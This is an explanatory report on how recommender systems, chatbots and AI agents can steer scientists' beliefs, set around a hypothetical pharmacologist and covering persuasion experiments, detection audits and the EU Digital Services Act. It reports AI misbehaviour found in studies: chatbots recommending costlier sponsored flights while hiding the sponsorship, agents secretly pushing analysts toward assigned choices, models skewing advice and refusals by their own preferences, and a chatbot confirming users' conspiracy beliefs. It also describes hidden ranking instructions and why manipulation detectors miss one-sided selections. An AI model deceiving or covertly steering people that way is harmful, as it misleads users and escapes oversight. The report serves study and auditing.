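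The public record for other large platforms is older. YouTube and Meta published work on reinforcement learning for recommenders around 2020, and Carroll and colleagues credited work of this kind with significant gains in real use. The companies' publications show that they were interested in optimizing over longer horizons, but not what horizons they use for their feeds today.

A ranking formula can unintentionally favour some content even when it doesn't optimise for long-term engagement. Li and Gao point out that a weighted sum of engagement lets likes make up for missing replies. Among tweets about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility sources and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones. In their simulation of X's 2023 ranking, which they fitted to real tweets, changing the weights did little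 to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotations worked better.

### Adding a target

In all these cases the influence is a side effect, and its direction depends on which tastes happen to bring the most engagement. In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, a study of YouTube, Alfano and colleagues similarly contrast the site's recommender, which favoured videos that people watch to the end, with designs that deliberately guide users in a prescribed direction. They found that the recommender promoted conspiracy theories, but could not say whether it did so more than a neutral system would have, because they had none to compare it with.

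The firm that wants Brandt to study its compound could not rely on a system trained for long-term clicks to steer her there as a side effect. If papers about her own drug attracted more clicks in the long run, the system would show her those. To steer her, the firm needs an objective that rewards particular content, such as a bonus for any paper about its compound.

The firm might need the bonus only briefly. Suppose topic A is Brandt's drug, topic B is the rival compound, and the service ranks topics by her chance of clicking on them next. With a bonus of 0.25, B scores 0.55 and A scores 0.50, so the service shows her B. After three rounds, her chance of clicking on B is 60%, and the firm can remove the bonus because ordinary ranking will keep showing her B. Anyone who inspected the service from the fourth round onwards would find a system that ranked only by clicks.

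A field experiment suggests that the effects of brief interventions can last in this way. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform that was trying to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep for a randomly chosen group of users. These users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase continued for weeks after the boost ended.

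Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. The campaign produced new data on how much these users liked the videos, and the recommender kept recommending related ones. They think the recommender discovered an existing taste. That is plausible and fits their viewing records, but a taste created by the campaign might have left similar records. Either way, the platform made a lasting change to what people saw, and the result was the opposite of what it intended. A firm that tried the same thing on Brandt could not be sure of the direction of the effect.

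Training a system to steer people towards a target over the long term would also be harder with scientists than with people who watch short videos, because the system needs a great deal of feedback to learn which sequences of recommendations work. Carroll and colleagues used 10,000 simulated sequences of ten choices each, whereas Brandt chooses a new project every few years. A system trained to change researchers' projects would have to learn from substitutes, such as which papers they open or save, and these might be poor guides to what they eventually study.

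### Instructions in plain language

An objective about content used to take some work to specify. The firm might have given engineers a list of papers to promote, or paid people to label thousands of examples. CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll, Foote and colleagues built, replaces this with a sentence. Its purpose is to give users more control. A user might ask for films with bad weather in them, or tell the system never to recommend war films, and it adds the request to the usual score:

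score = usual score + *w* × how well the item fits the request.

The weight *w* determines how much the request counts against the user's past behaviour. Asking a language model to judge every item each time a user made a request would be far too slow, so the team trained a faster substitute:

1. One language model wrote requests of the kind that users might make, and another scored how well various films matched them. This produced 220,000 examples.
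2. The team trained two smaller models on these scores. One turns a request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a film, so that multiplying the two lists gives roughly the score the language model would have given.
3. The system calculates the films' numbers in advance. A new request then needs only one calculation by a language model, and the feed can change at once.

Because this takes little computation, the request can affect which items the system initially considers as well as the order of the final few.

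Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, compared CTRL-Rec with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with CTRL-Rec and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked about the same share of films as interesting either way. The group was small and made up of enthusiasts, and the films were mostly well known, so information about them was probably in the language models' training data. Nobody has tested whether the method works as well for newly published drug trials.

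Another of the team's tests, more relevant to steering, took pairs of users from a film database and tried to make the first user's recommendations resemble the second's. A language model compared the two lists, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times. Filters alone closed much of the gap, and CTRL-Rec closed between about 30% and 45% of what remained. The team intended this to measure how much freedom users have, but the language model was working towards a list that someone else had chosen, and it would have worked the same way if a firm had supplied that list. The test changed only what appeared in the feed and involved no readers, so it could not measure changes in their tastes.

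The formula works the same way whoever writes the request. In CTRL-Rec, the user writes the request and the platform sets its weight, although Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set the weight too. A literature service could give Brandt a box for her own request and add a second request that she never sees: "among equally relevant trials, prefer those in which the drug failed." If the language model understood this instruction well enough, the service could apply it to every new trial without anyone at the firm reading them.

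Some hidden instructions would be helpful. A university library might ask the service to rank large trials above small ones for all its researchers, which would protect Brandt from the five small failures that misled her. She would still want to know that the library had done this. A plain-English instruction is easier to disclose than a preference the model learned in training. If the service showed her every instruction that affected her results, with its weight, she could read them in a minute.

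## Persuasion by chatbots and the effect of personalisation

A literature service with a hidden instruction can control which papers Brandt sees, but it cannot answer her objections the way a chatbot can. If she points out that the failed trials were small, a chatbot can give her another reason to doubt the drug, chosen to suit what it knows about her. Many people who worry about AI persuasion expect this kind of personalisation to make chatbots much more persuasive.

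Most of the evidence comes from British adults discussing politics. Some comes from an experiment with professional data analysts, which resembles Brandt's situation more closely than the trials on X and Meta do.

### What personal data adds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests of persuasion by chatbots, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which was later published in *Science*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

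The team gave models personal information in three ways:

1. They put the participant's first rating, and the participant's written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations together with each person's attitudes, reasons and nine further facts, such as age, gender and party.
3. They used the same information to train a second model, which picked the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

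On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (0.22 to 0.64), less than other changes did, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so a persuader who knew nothing about them in advance would have kept roughly 95% of the effect.

| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |
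| A reward model choosing the replies, in open models | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Personal information | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their *post-training*, the further training a model gets after learning from general text. The reward model, a form of post-training aimed at persuasion, learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, shifted people's views by about 9 points instead of about 6, which matched a much larger commercial model. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it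 by up to 27%. But the reward model added only 0.63 points to the shift from commercial models, not much more than personal information did.

One possible reason personal information helped so little is that a model without it can still read what participants type and respond to their objections. The experiments therefore measured the value of knowing more about someone at the start, which is only part of tailoring an argument.

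Models may also be bad at using information about a person. *Digital twins version 2.0*, by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman, describes an evaluation in which language models predicted how particular people had responded in 19 studies. The average correlation between prediction and response, where 1 would be perfect, was 0.08 when the model had no information about the person, 0.15 when it had their demographics and 0.20 when it had detailed information. A firm with years of Brandt's searches would know more about her than her age and party, but it might not be able to do much with the extra detail.

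Earlier experiments had led many researchers to expect a larger effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues count personalisation among the techniques that previous work had found persuasive. The difference may come partly from the size of the studies. An experiment with a few hundred people could not reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points, so any significant gain it reported would have to be much larger. Personalisation may also work better in single messages, which can't adapt to a reader's replies, than in conversations. A more personal manner doesn't seem to add much either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a chatbot's personality changed how much people trusted it but did not reliably change their decisions.

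### Why facts persuaded

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Telling it to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive and shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

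To find out why, the team counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.30 points. At that rate, all the personal information had about the same effect as one or two more claims. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the conditions.

Extra facts could persuade because each one moves the listener a little, because people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. If the last explanation is right, it would help explain why personal information added so little. A chatbot that gives Brandt 25 reasons to doubt her drug may include one that worries her even if it has no information about her.

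The team used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Chatbots were usually less accurate in the conditions where they were more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

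The errors seem to have been a by-product, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This matters for Brandt because a firm might persuade almost as well using only true material. A model that needs 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of good ones in a political argument, but a model arguing about a well-studied drug could draw on dozens of real trials.

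### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing chatbots with skilled people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 typed conversations. It is the current version of a preprint first released in June 2026 as "AI systems out-persuade expert humans". Participants rated a British policy before and after discussing it with a person or an AI system. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

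The team chose some of the human persuaders through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the ten policies themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
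|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

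The AI's advantage seems to have come from its speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that the partner had made things up.

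In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. However, the canvassers had to type, whereas much of their experience was presumably in person.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the team contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The team also detected no effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A firm could get around this fading by timing its persuasion. If a chatbot persuaded Brandt in the week she chose her grant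 application, she would be committed to the project even if her doubts about the drug later disappeared.

The trials provide some evidence on whether knowledge protects people from persuasion. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). But the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public with some knowledge of a policy, not specialists, and the figures compare AI with human persuaders rather than measuring how much the AI moved each group.

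### Advice that follows the model's preferences

In these experiments, the researchers told the AI which way to steer users. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models steer users without being told to. They first measured five leading models' preferences among organisations and other entities, using two separate methods that gave consistent answers. All five then gave users donation advice in line with those preferences, and refused more often when asked to recommend donations to entities they preferred less.

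Models also have preferences among research topics, so an AI research assistant might similarly favour some projects. But Slama and colleagues used simulated users, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of their work, so they could not show that the advice changed what anyone did.

An experiment with real people suggests that the choice a model makes when asked directly might not match the advice it gives in conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. When asked directly, the model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same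 as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

Participants found the AI much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but the amounts they gave hardly differed. Those who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those advised by a human and £30.40 for those given no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, although a study of this size could have missed a difference of a few pounds. Maier and colleagues think the model went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%.

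The contrast with the Save the Children experiment suggests that instructions matter a great deal. That AI was instructed to raise donations and had a tested strategy, whereas ChatGPT-5.5 had only been asked to advise. The two cases also differed in their stakes and questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, a firm that wanted to change Brandt's mind would do better to give the assistant a goal than to rely on its default leanings.

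Advice can also steer people when it contains no recommendation. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that people who discussed moral dilemmas with three language models shifted their priorities towards personal concerns, even though the models left the decision to them. The shift was temporary, and it counts as side-effect influence because nobody had intended it.

### Chatbots with sponsors

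Companies have begun to sell advertising in chatbots, which gives them a reason to favour some answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle the conflict between the company's interests and the user's. They set each model up as a travel assistant and suggested, but did not require, that it prioritise flights from certain airlines. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation. The choice was between a cheap flight and a sponsor's flight that cost nearly twice as much.

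Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The models rarely gave false information about the flights, but some described the sponsored one very favourably or left out the prices. They also tended not to disclose the sponsorship, which GPT-5.1 omitted 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time.

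Here, information about the person made a large difference. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. These percentages show which customers the models steered, but don't measure how well the models persuaded them.

No real customers took part, and newer models may behave differently. But a traveller can compare prices before paying. If a literature assistant had a similar instruction to prioritise failed trials, Brandt would have nothing like a price that she could check to notice the problem.

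### Distorted beliefs in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They filtered out purely technical exchanges and had another Claude model rate each remaining conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

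These figures measure risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe. In some cases, though, users said they had acted on a conspiracy theory after Claude confirmed it. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so training a chatbot to please people might make the problem worse.

The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Claude was agreeing with claims users had brought to it, not pushing them in a particular direction. Severe distortion of this kind is rare and differs from the steering that Brandt faces.

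The study would probably also have missed steering that used only true information. According to Anthropic, its scale for distorted beliefs runs from accurate information given with appropriate humility to invented facts or confirmed delusions. A chatbot that told Brandt about five real failed trials and mentioned that they were small would get the best possible rating even if it had left out forty others, because nothing in the transcript would show the omission.

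### Analysts who took on their agent's preferences

In October 2026 Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published an experiment on experts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they recruited analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences. Fifty of the analysts used Claude Code, an *AI agent* that can write and run analyses by itself, to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advice programme.

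Each analyst had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers secretly gave every agent a randomly chosen option to favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to concede if the evidence went against it.

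The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The same rate would result if the agents had decided 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently, agreeing with the agents half the time. Some analysts had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed.

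Few participants seemed to realise how much they had relied on the agent. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the argument had come from. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the agents had influenced this half about as much as the others.

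The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. With about 25 people in each group, this gap could easily be chance. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, but the choice of methods can change those results. If Brandt were combining the trials of her drug and faced four choices of method, each with an option that would make the drug look slightly worse, an agent this influential would get her to pick all four of those options about 55% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. This assumes that the choices are independent.

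Expertise gave these analysts little protection, even though they were trained to make this kind of decision. This may be partly because both options were reasonable, so their training gave them no grounds to refuse. The experiment doesn't show that an agent could talk an expert into a bad method or a false conclusion. But scientists often choose between reasonable options, as in Brandt's choice between two projects.

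The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences and tested only one task. Serious errors were less common among analysts who used an agent (three of 50) than among those who chose to work without one (six of 11), though the second group had less experience. The researchers were mainly concerned about unintended influence. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes their warning that arbitrary preferences in AI agents could affect policy decisions and the direction of research.

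AI agents are themselves easy to sway. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three commercial agents analysed financial data to see whether investors could time the market. Each agent received the same data three times, with one sentence of the instructions changed. The table shows how often each concluded that timing worked.

| Agent | Told that timing was very unlikely to work | Told nothing | Told that earlier research had found a real signal |
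|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A careful human analyst would also take earlier research into account, so some shift in the conclusions is reasonable. But the optimistic sentence cited no evidence, and it led to more positive conclusions even when the data contained no signal. A firm that could add one such sentence to Brandt's agent might change her results before the agent argued for anything.

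How many scientists this could affect depends on how many use agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

AI can also influence scientists through the people who review their work. In *Can peer review survive unrestricted AI use by reviewers?*, Hullman uses a detection tool to estimate that AI largely wrote about half the reviews of her own submissions to a leading machine learning conference. She cites the Anthropic experiment as a reason to worry that reviewers will pass on a model's preferences as their own, and that whole fields could drift away from what their researchers value. She suggests that conferences could provide the AI model that reviewers use, so that editors and authors can trace which parts of a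 review came from it.

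## Detecting a steered feed, and what European law requires

Someone who suspects that a feed is steering researchers could look for a skewed selection, a change in what researchers believe, or signs that somebody intended that change. Each needs separate evidence. Brandt's Monday email might favour failed trials without changing her mind. If she did change her mind, the email might not be the reason, and even if it was, that would not show that the rival firm had arranged it.

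Most of the methods for detecting influence come from studies of ordinary users of social media and chatbots. None of the audits described below examined a feed of scientific papers.

### Test accounts, donated data and browser extensions

In an *audit*, outsiders systematically test what a system shows to whom. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, distinguishes audits that use automated accounts from those that rely on human participants.

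The automated accounts, often called sock puppets, imitate a type of user. For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 accounts that posed as people aged 22 to 25. They trained each account on either left- or right-leaning channels, matched by popularity, and then checked whether TikTok's recommendations reflected that leaning. Playing a video could affect later recommendations, so they collected the recommended videos without playing them. Some requests failed, leaving about 60 videos per account.

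The auditor knows everything a test account has done, so a real user's habits cannot obscure the result. The main weakness is that a test account cannot fully imitate a real user. An auditor could make an account search for nerve pain drugs, but could not easily give it Brandt's ten years of reading. If the firm targeted her by name, nothing unusual would appear in the test account's feed. Platforms can also make such audits harder. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), many audits examined YouTube because it gave outside programs the data they needed, but it no longer does.

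Donated data show what happened to real people. In the UK and the EU, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them and pass the data on to researchers. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber's pay and prices, explains how researchers use this right. The main weakness is that outsiders often don't know what data a company collects. A literature service might have a record of every paper Brandt opened but no record of the papers it showed her on page three.

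A browser extension can record the feed as it arrives, but many people soon remove it. An extension by Stray and colleagues that re-ranked feeds on three platforms had 17,095 installations, and only 9,386 people (55%) kept it for at least a week. If a third of a specialty's 300 members installed an extension and dropped out at the same rate, about 55 would remain after a week, and they might not be typical of the specialty.

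With any of these methods, the auditor also has to work out what an unskewed feed would have shown. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) avoids this difficulty by comparing posts with identical text on Bluesky, a social network with thousands of independently run feeds. The researchers found 64,853 sets of such posts across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whom a feed had never shown before also ranked lower, by slightly more than the difference between fourth and fifth place. This pattern may be unintentional, since it resembles how other recommenders make popular items more popular by showing them more often.

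An auditor could test Brandt's literature service in a similar way by pairing trials of the same size, design and age that differ in whether the drug worked. If the trial in which the drug failed usually ranked higher, the ranking would depend on the result or on something associated with it, such as clicks.

### Sixty-five papers out of a hundred

Suppose half of all the relevant papers support a hypothesis about the cause of nerve pain, and 65 of the 100 papers shown to a reader do. If the feed were a random sample, we would expect 50 supporting papers, with a standard deviation of

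√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

Sixty-five is three standard deviations above 50, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000.

Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. In a weekly email of 20 papers, 13 or more would fall on the same side by chance about one week in four. Auditing many people also produces false alarms. If an auditor checked 1,000 readers whose feeds were all random, about three would have feeds as skewed as the larger sample above.

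A result of 65 out of 100 is good evidence that the selection was not random. But it does not prove steering, because the reader's own interests also skew the selection. In this example, she mostly clicks on laboratory studies, which tend to support the hypothesis, so the service shows her more of them.

| | Papers in the field | Supporting | Papers in her feed | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
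| Laboratory studies | 200 | 150 | 80 | 60 |
| Studies of patients | 200 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 100 | 65 |

Within each type of study, the feed has the same proportion of supporting papers as the field, so an auditor who compared laboratory studies only with other laboratory studies would find nothing wrong. This would not rule out steering, because a firm that wanted to promote the hypothesis could have produced the same numbers by telling the service to favour laboratory studies.

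The auditor must also know the full pool of relevant papers, for the same reason as with Brandt's five genuine studies. If 60% of the papers in the field support the hypothesis, we would expect 60 of the 100 papers in the feed to support it, and chance would produce a gap of five or more about a third of the time. To find the true share, someone has to list every relevant paper, including those the service never shows, and judge what each one supports. Clinical trial registries make this easier in medicine, but for most scientific questions nobody has made such a list.

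Counting papers also ignores their order. A service could show 50 papers on each side and put all the supporting ones first.

### Measuring a change in belief

To learn whether a feed changes beliefs, researchers have to give different feeds to different people and compare their answers. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

*n* = 15.68 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.68 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

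Reliably detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, like that of switching on X's algorithm, takes about 1,090 people per group. Many specialties don't have that many members. If a specialty could provide 150 people per group, a study could reliably detect only effects above about 0.32 standard deviations.

Smaller effects could still matter, since a shift of 0.12 standard deviations could change about one in twenty project choices. A trial of 300 pharmacologists split into two groups would miss an effect of that size more than 80% of the time.

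In a small field, researchers can make do with fewer participants by asking people what they believe before the trial as well as after it. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.7, the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.12 would fall to about 555 per group.

They could also randomise questions instead of people. Suppose each of the 300 pharmacologists receives reading on eight questions, with a slanted selection for a random four. This gives 1,200 answers with a slanted selection and 1,200 without, which is enough if a person's answers to different questions are mostly unrelated. But the result would be an average over eight questions, which could hide an effect on the one question a firm like Brandt's rival needs to influence.

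### Tests for manipulative text

An easier option is to look for signs of manipulation in what an AI system writes. Google DeepMind did this for its Gemini 3 Pro model and published some of the results with the model in 2025. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, give a fuller account. They recruited 10,101 members of the public in Britain, the United States and India and asked each for an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The participants were then randomly assigned to one of three groups:

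1. The first group read cards with arguments for one side.
2. The second group talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive.
3. The third group talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics.

Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It flagged 30.3% of replies when the model being checked had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when that model had only the goal.

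More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions of the model persuaded people more than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but not at reversing opinions or getting people to commit money. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's view, while those who heard attacks on other groups were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

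A detector's error rates matter most when manipulation is rare. Akbulut and colleagues assessed their detector using 5,401 human annotations and ratings by experts and their own team. For illustration, suppose a detector catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it flagged 30.3% of replies, about one flag in nine would be false, but if it flagged 8.8%, more than half would be false.

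This detector would probably miss a one-sided selection of real trials, as would Anthropic's scale for distorted beliefs, because leaving out evidence is not one of the eight tactics it checks for. The experiment could not measure the effect of such a selection either, because all three groups received one-sided information. It measured how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided arguments.

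In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing detectors can tell when people change their minds. They had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, with a hidden incentive behind some of its replies, such as selling a product. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The team applied detection methods from four earlier projects, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Eight of the scores had almost no correlation with how far beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

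When Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict each person's change of belief, their predictions were better but still poor. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes and were off by 14.3 points on average. Predicting no change for everybody would have given an average error of about 16 points, the average size of the real changes. Llama 3.1's predictions were slightly worse than predicting no change.

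Tests with simulated users cannot show whether a model changes people's beliefs. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models for manipulation, but GPT-4o acts as both the user and the judge.

### Proof of intention

The best evidence of the tobacco companies' intentions was their internal documents. Similar evidence for a feed would be a hidden instruction, a contract, or messages in which staff discussed the target. Outsiders seldom see such material, and regulators who obtain it might not publish it. Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the European Commission generally presumes the evidence it collects is confidential. The Commission's decision to fine X became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

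That decision shows how useful such a document can be. It describes how X showed paying subscribers' replies more prominently and boosted them further for more expensive subscriptions. The Commission said this let subscribers "pay for reach", which is roughly what the firm would want to do with papers in Brandt's feed.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to *very large* services, which the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) defines as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of the DSA's articles matter most for a research feed.

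| Article | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain in plain language the main criteria for recommendations and how users can change them |
| 34 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess the systemic risks that the service creates |
| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | Offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user |
| 40 | Very large platforms and search engines | Give researchers access to data |

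If a platform secretly gave extra weight to papers about the rival compound, Article 27 would probably require it to disclose this, because its published explanation must include the most significant criteria, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. But someone has to check that the explanation is complete, and an auditor who only read it would miss the hidden weighting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a review of the official audits of large platforms, found that auditors had checked the rules on user control in different ways. The reports on Facebook and Instagram had nearly identical methods and conclusions, although the platforms differ.

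Article 34 covers risks to elections, public health, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing, among others, but does not name the distortion of science. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because this affects news publishers and media diversity. Scientists could make a similar argument about public health if a slanted feed led doctors to neglect an effective drug. But the risk has to be systemic, so one pharmacologist changing projects would not be enough.

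Article 38 would let Brandt stop a very large service from choosing papers based on her profile, but the service could still put failed trials first for everybody. The option to turn off profiling might be more useful to an auditor, because a reader's past clicks could then not be the reason that 65 of 100 papers supported the same hypothesis.

Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A team could propose a similar study of which drug trials an AI assistant cites, but the team would have to explain how a slanted selection would create a systemic risk.

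### Scholarly tools outside the Act

Many tools scientists use fall outside some or all of these rules. Bird & Bird's *First deadline to publish average monthly active users* describes a platform as a service that hosts information its users provide and makes it public. A search engine lets people search "in principle, all websites". An academic social network where researchers upload papers is a platform, so Article 27 applies to it unless the company is small enough to be exempt. A search engine for scientific papers covers only those papers, and a weekly email that lists new journal articles hosts nothing for its users, so both probably fall outside all four articles.

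The EU has only a few million researchers, so a service used mainly by them could hardly reach 45 million users a month. Of Brandt's three services, the Act clearly covers only the social media feed, assuming she uses a large platform such as X. Whether the Act covers her AI search tool depends on which tool she uses.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The additional duties that come with this designation apply by January 2027.

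The designation leaves open whether it covers answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has not decided. If Brandt asked the chatbot about her drug and it answered from its training alone, she might have less protection than if it had searched.

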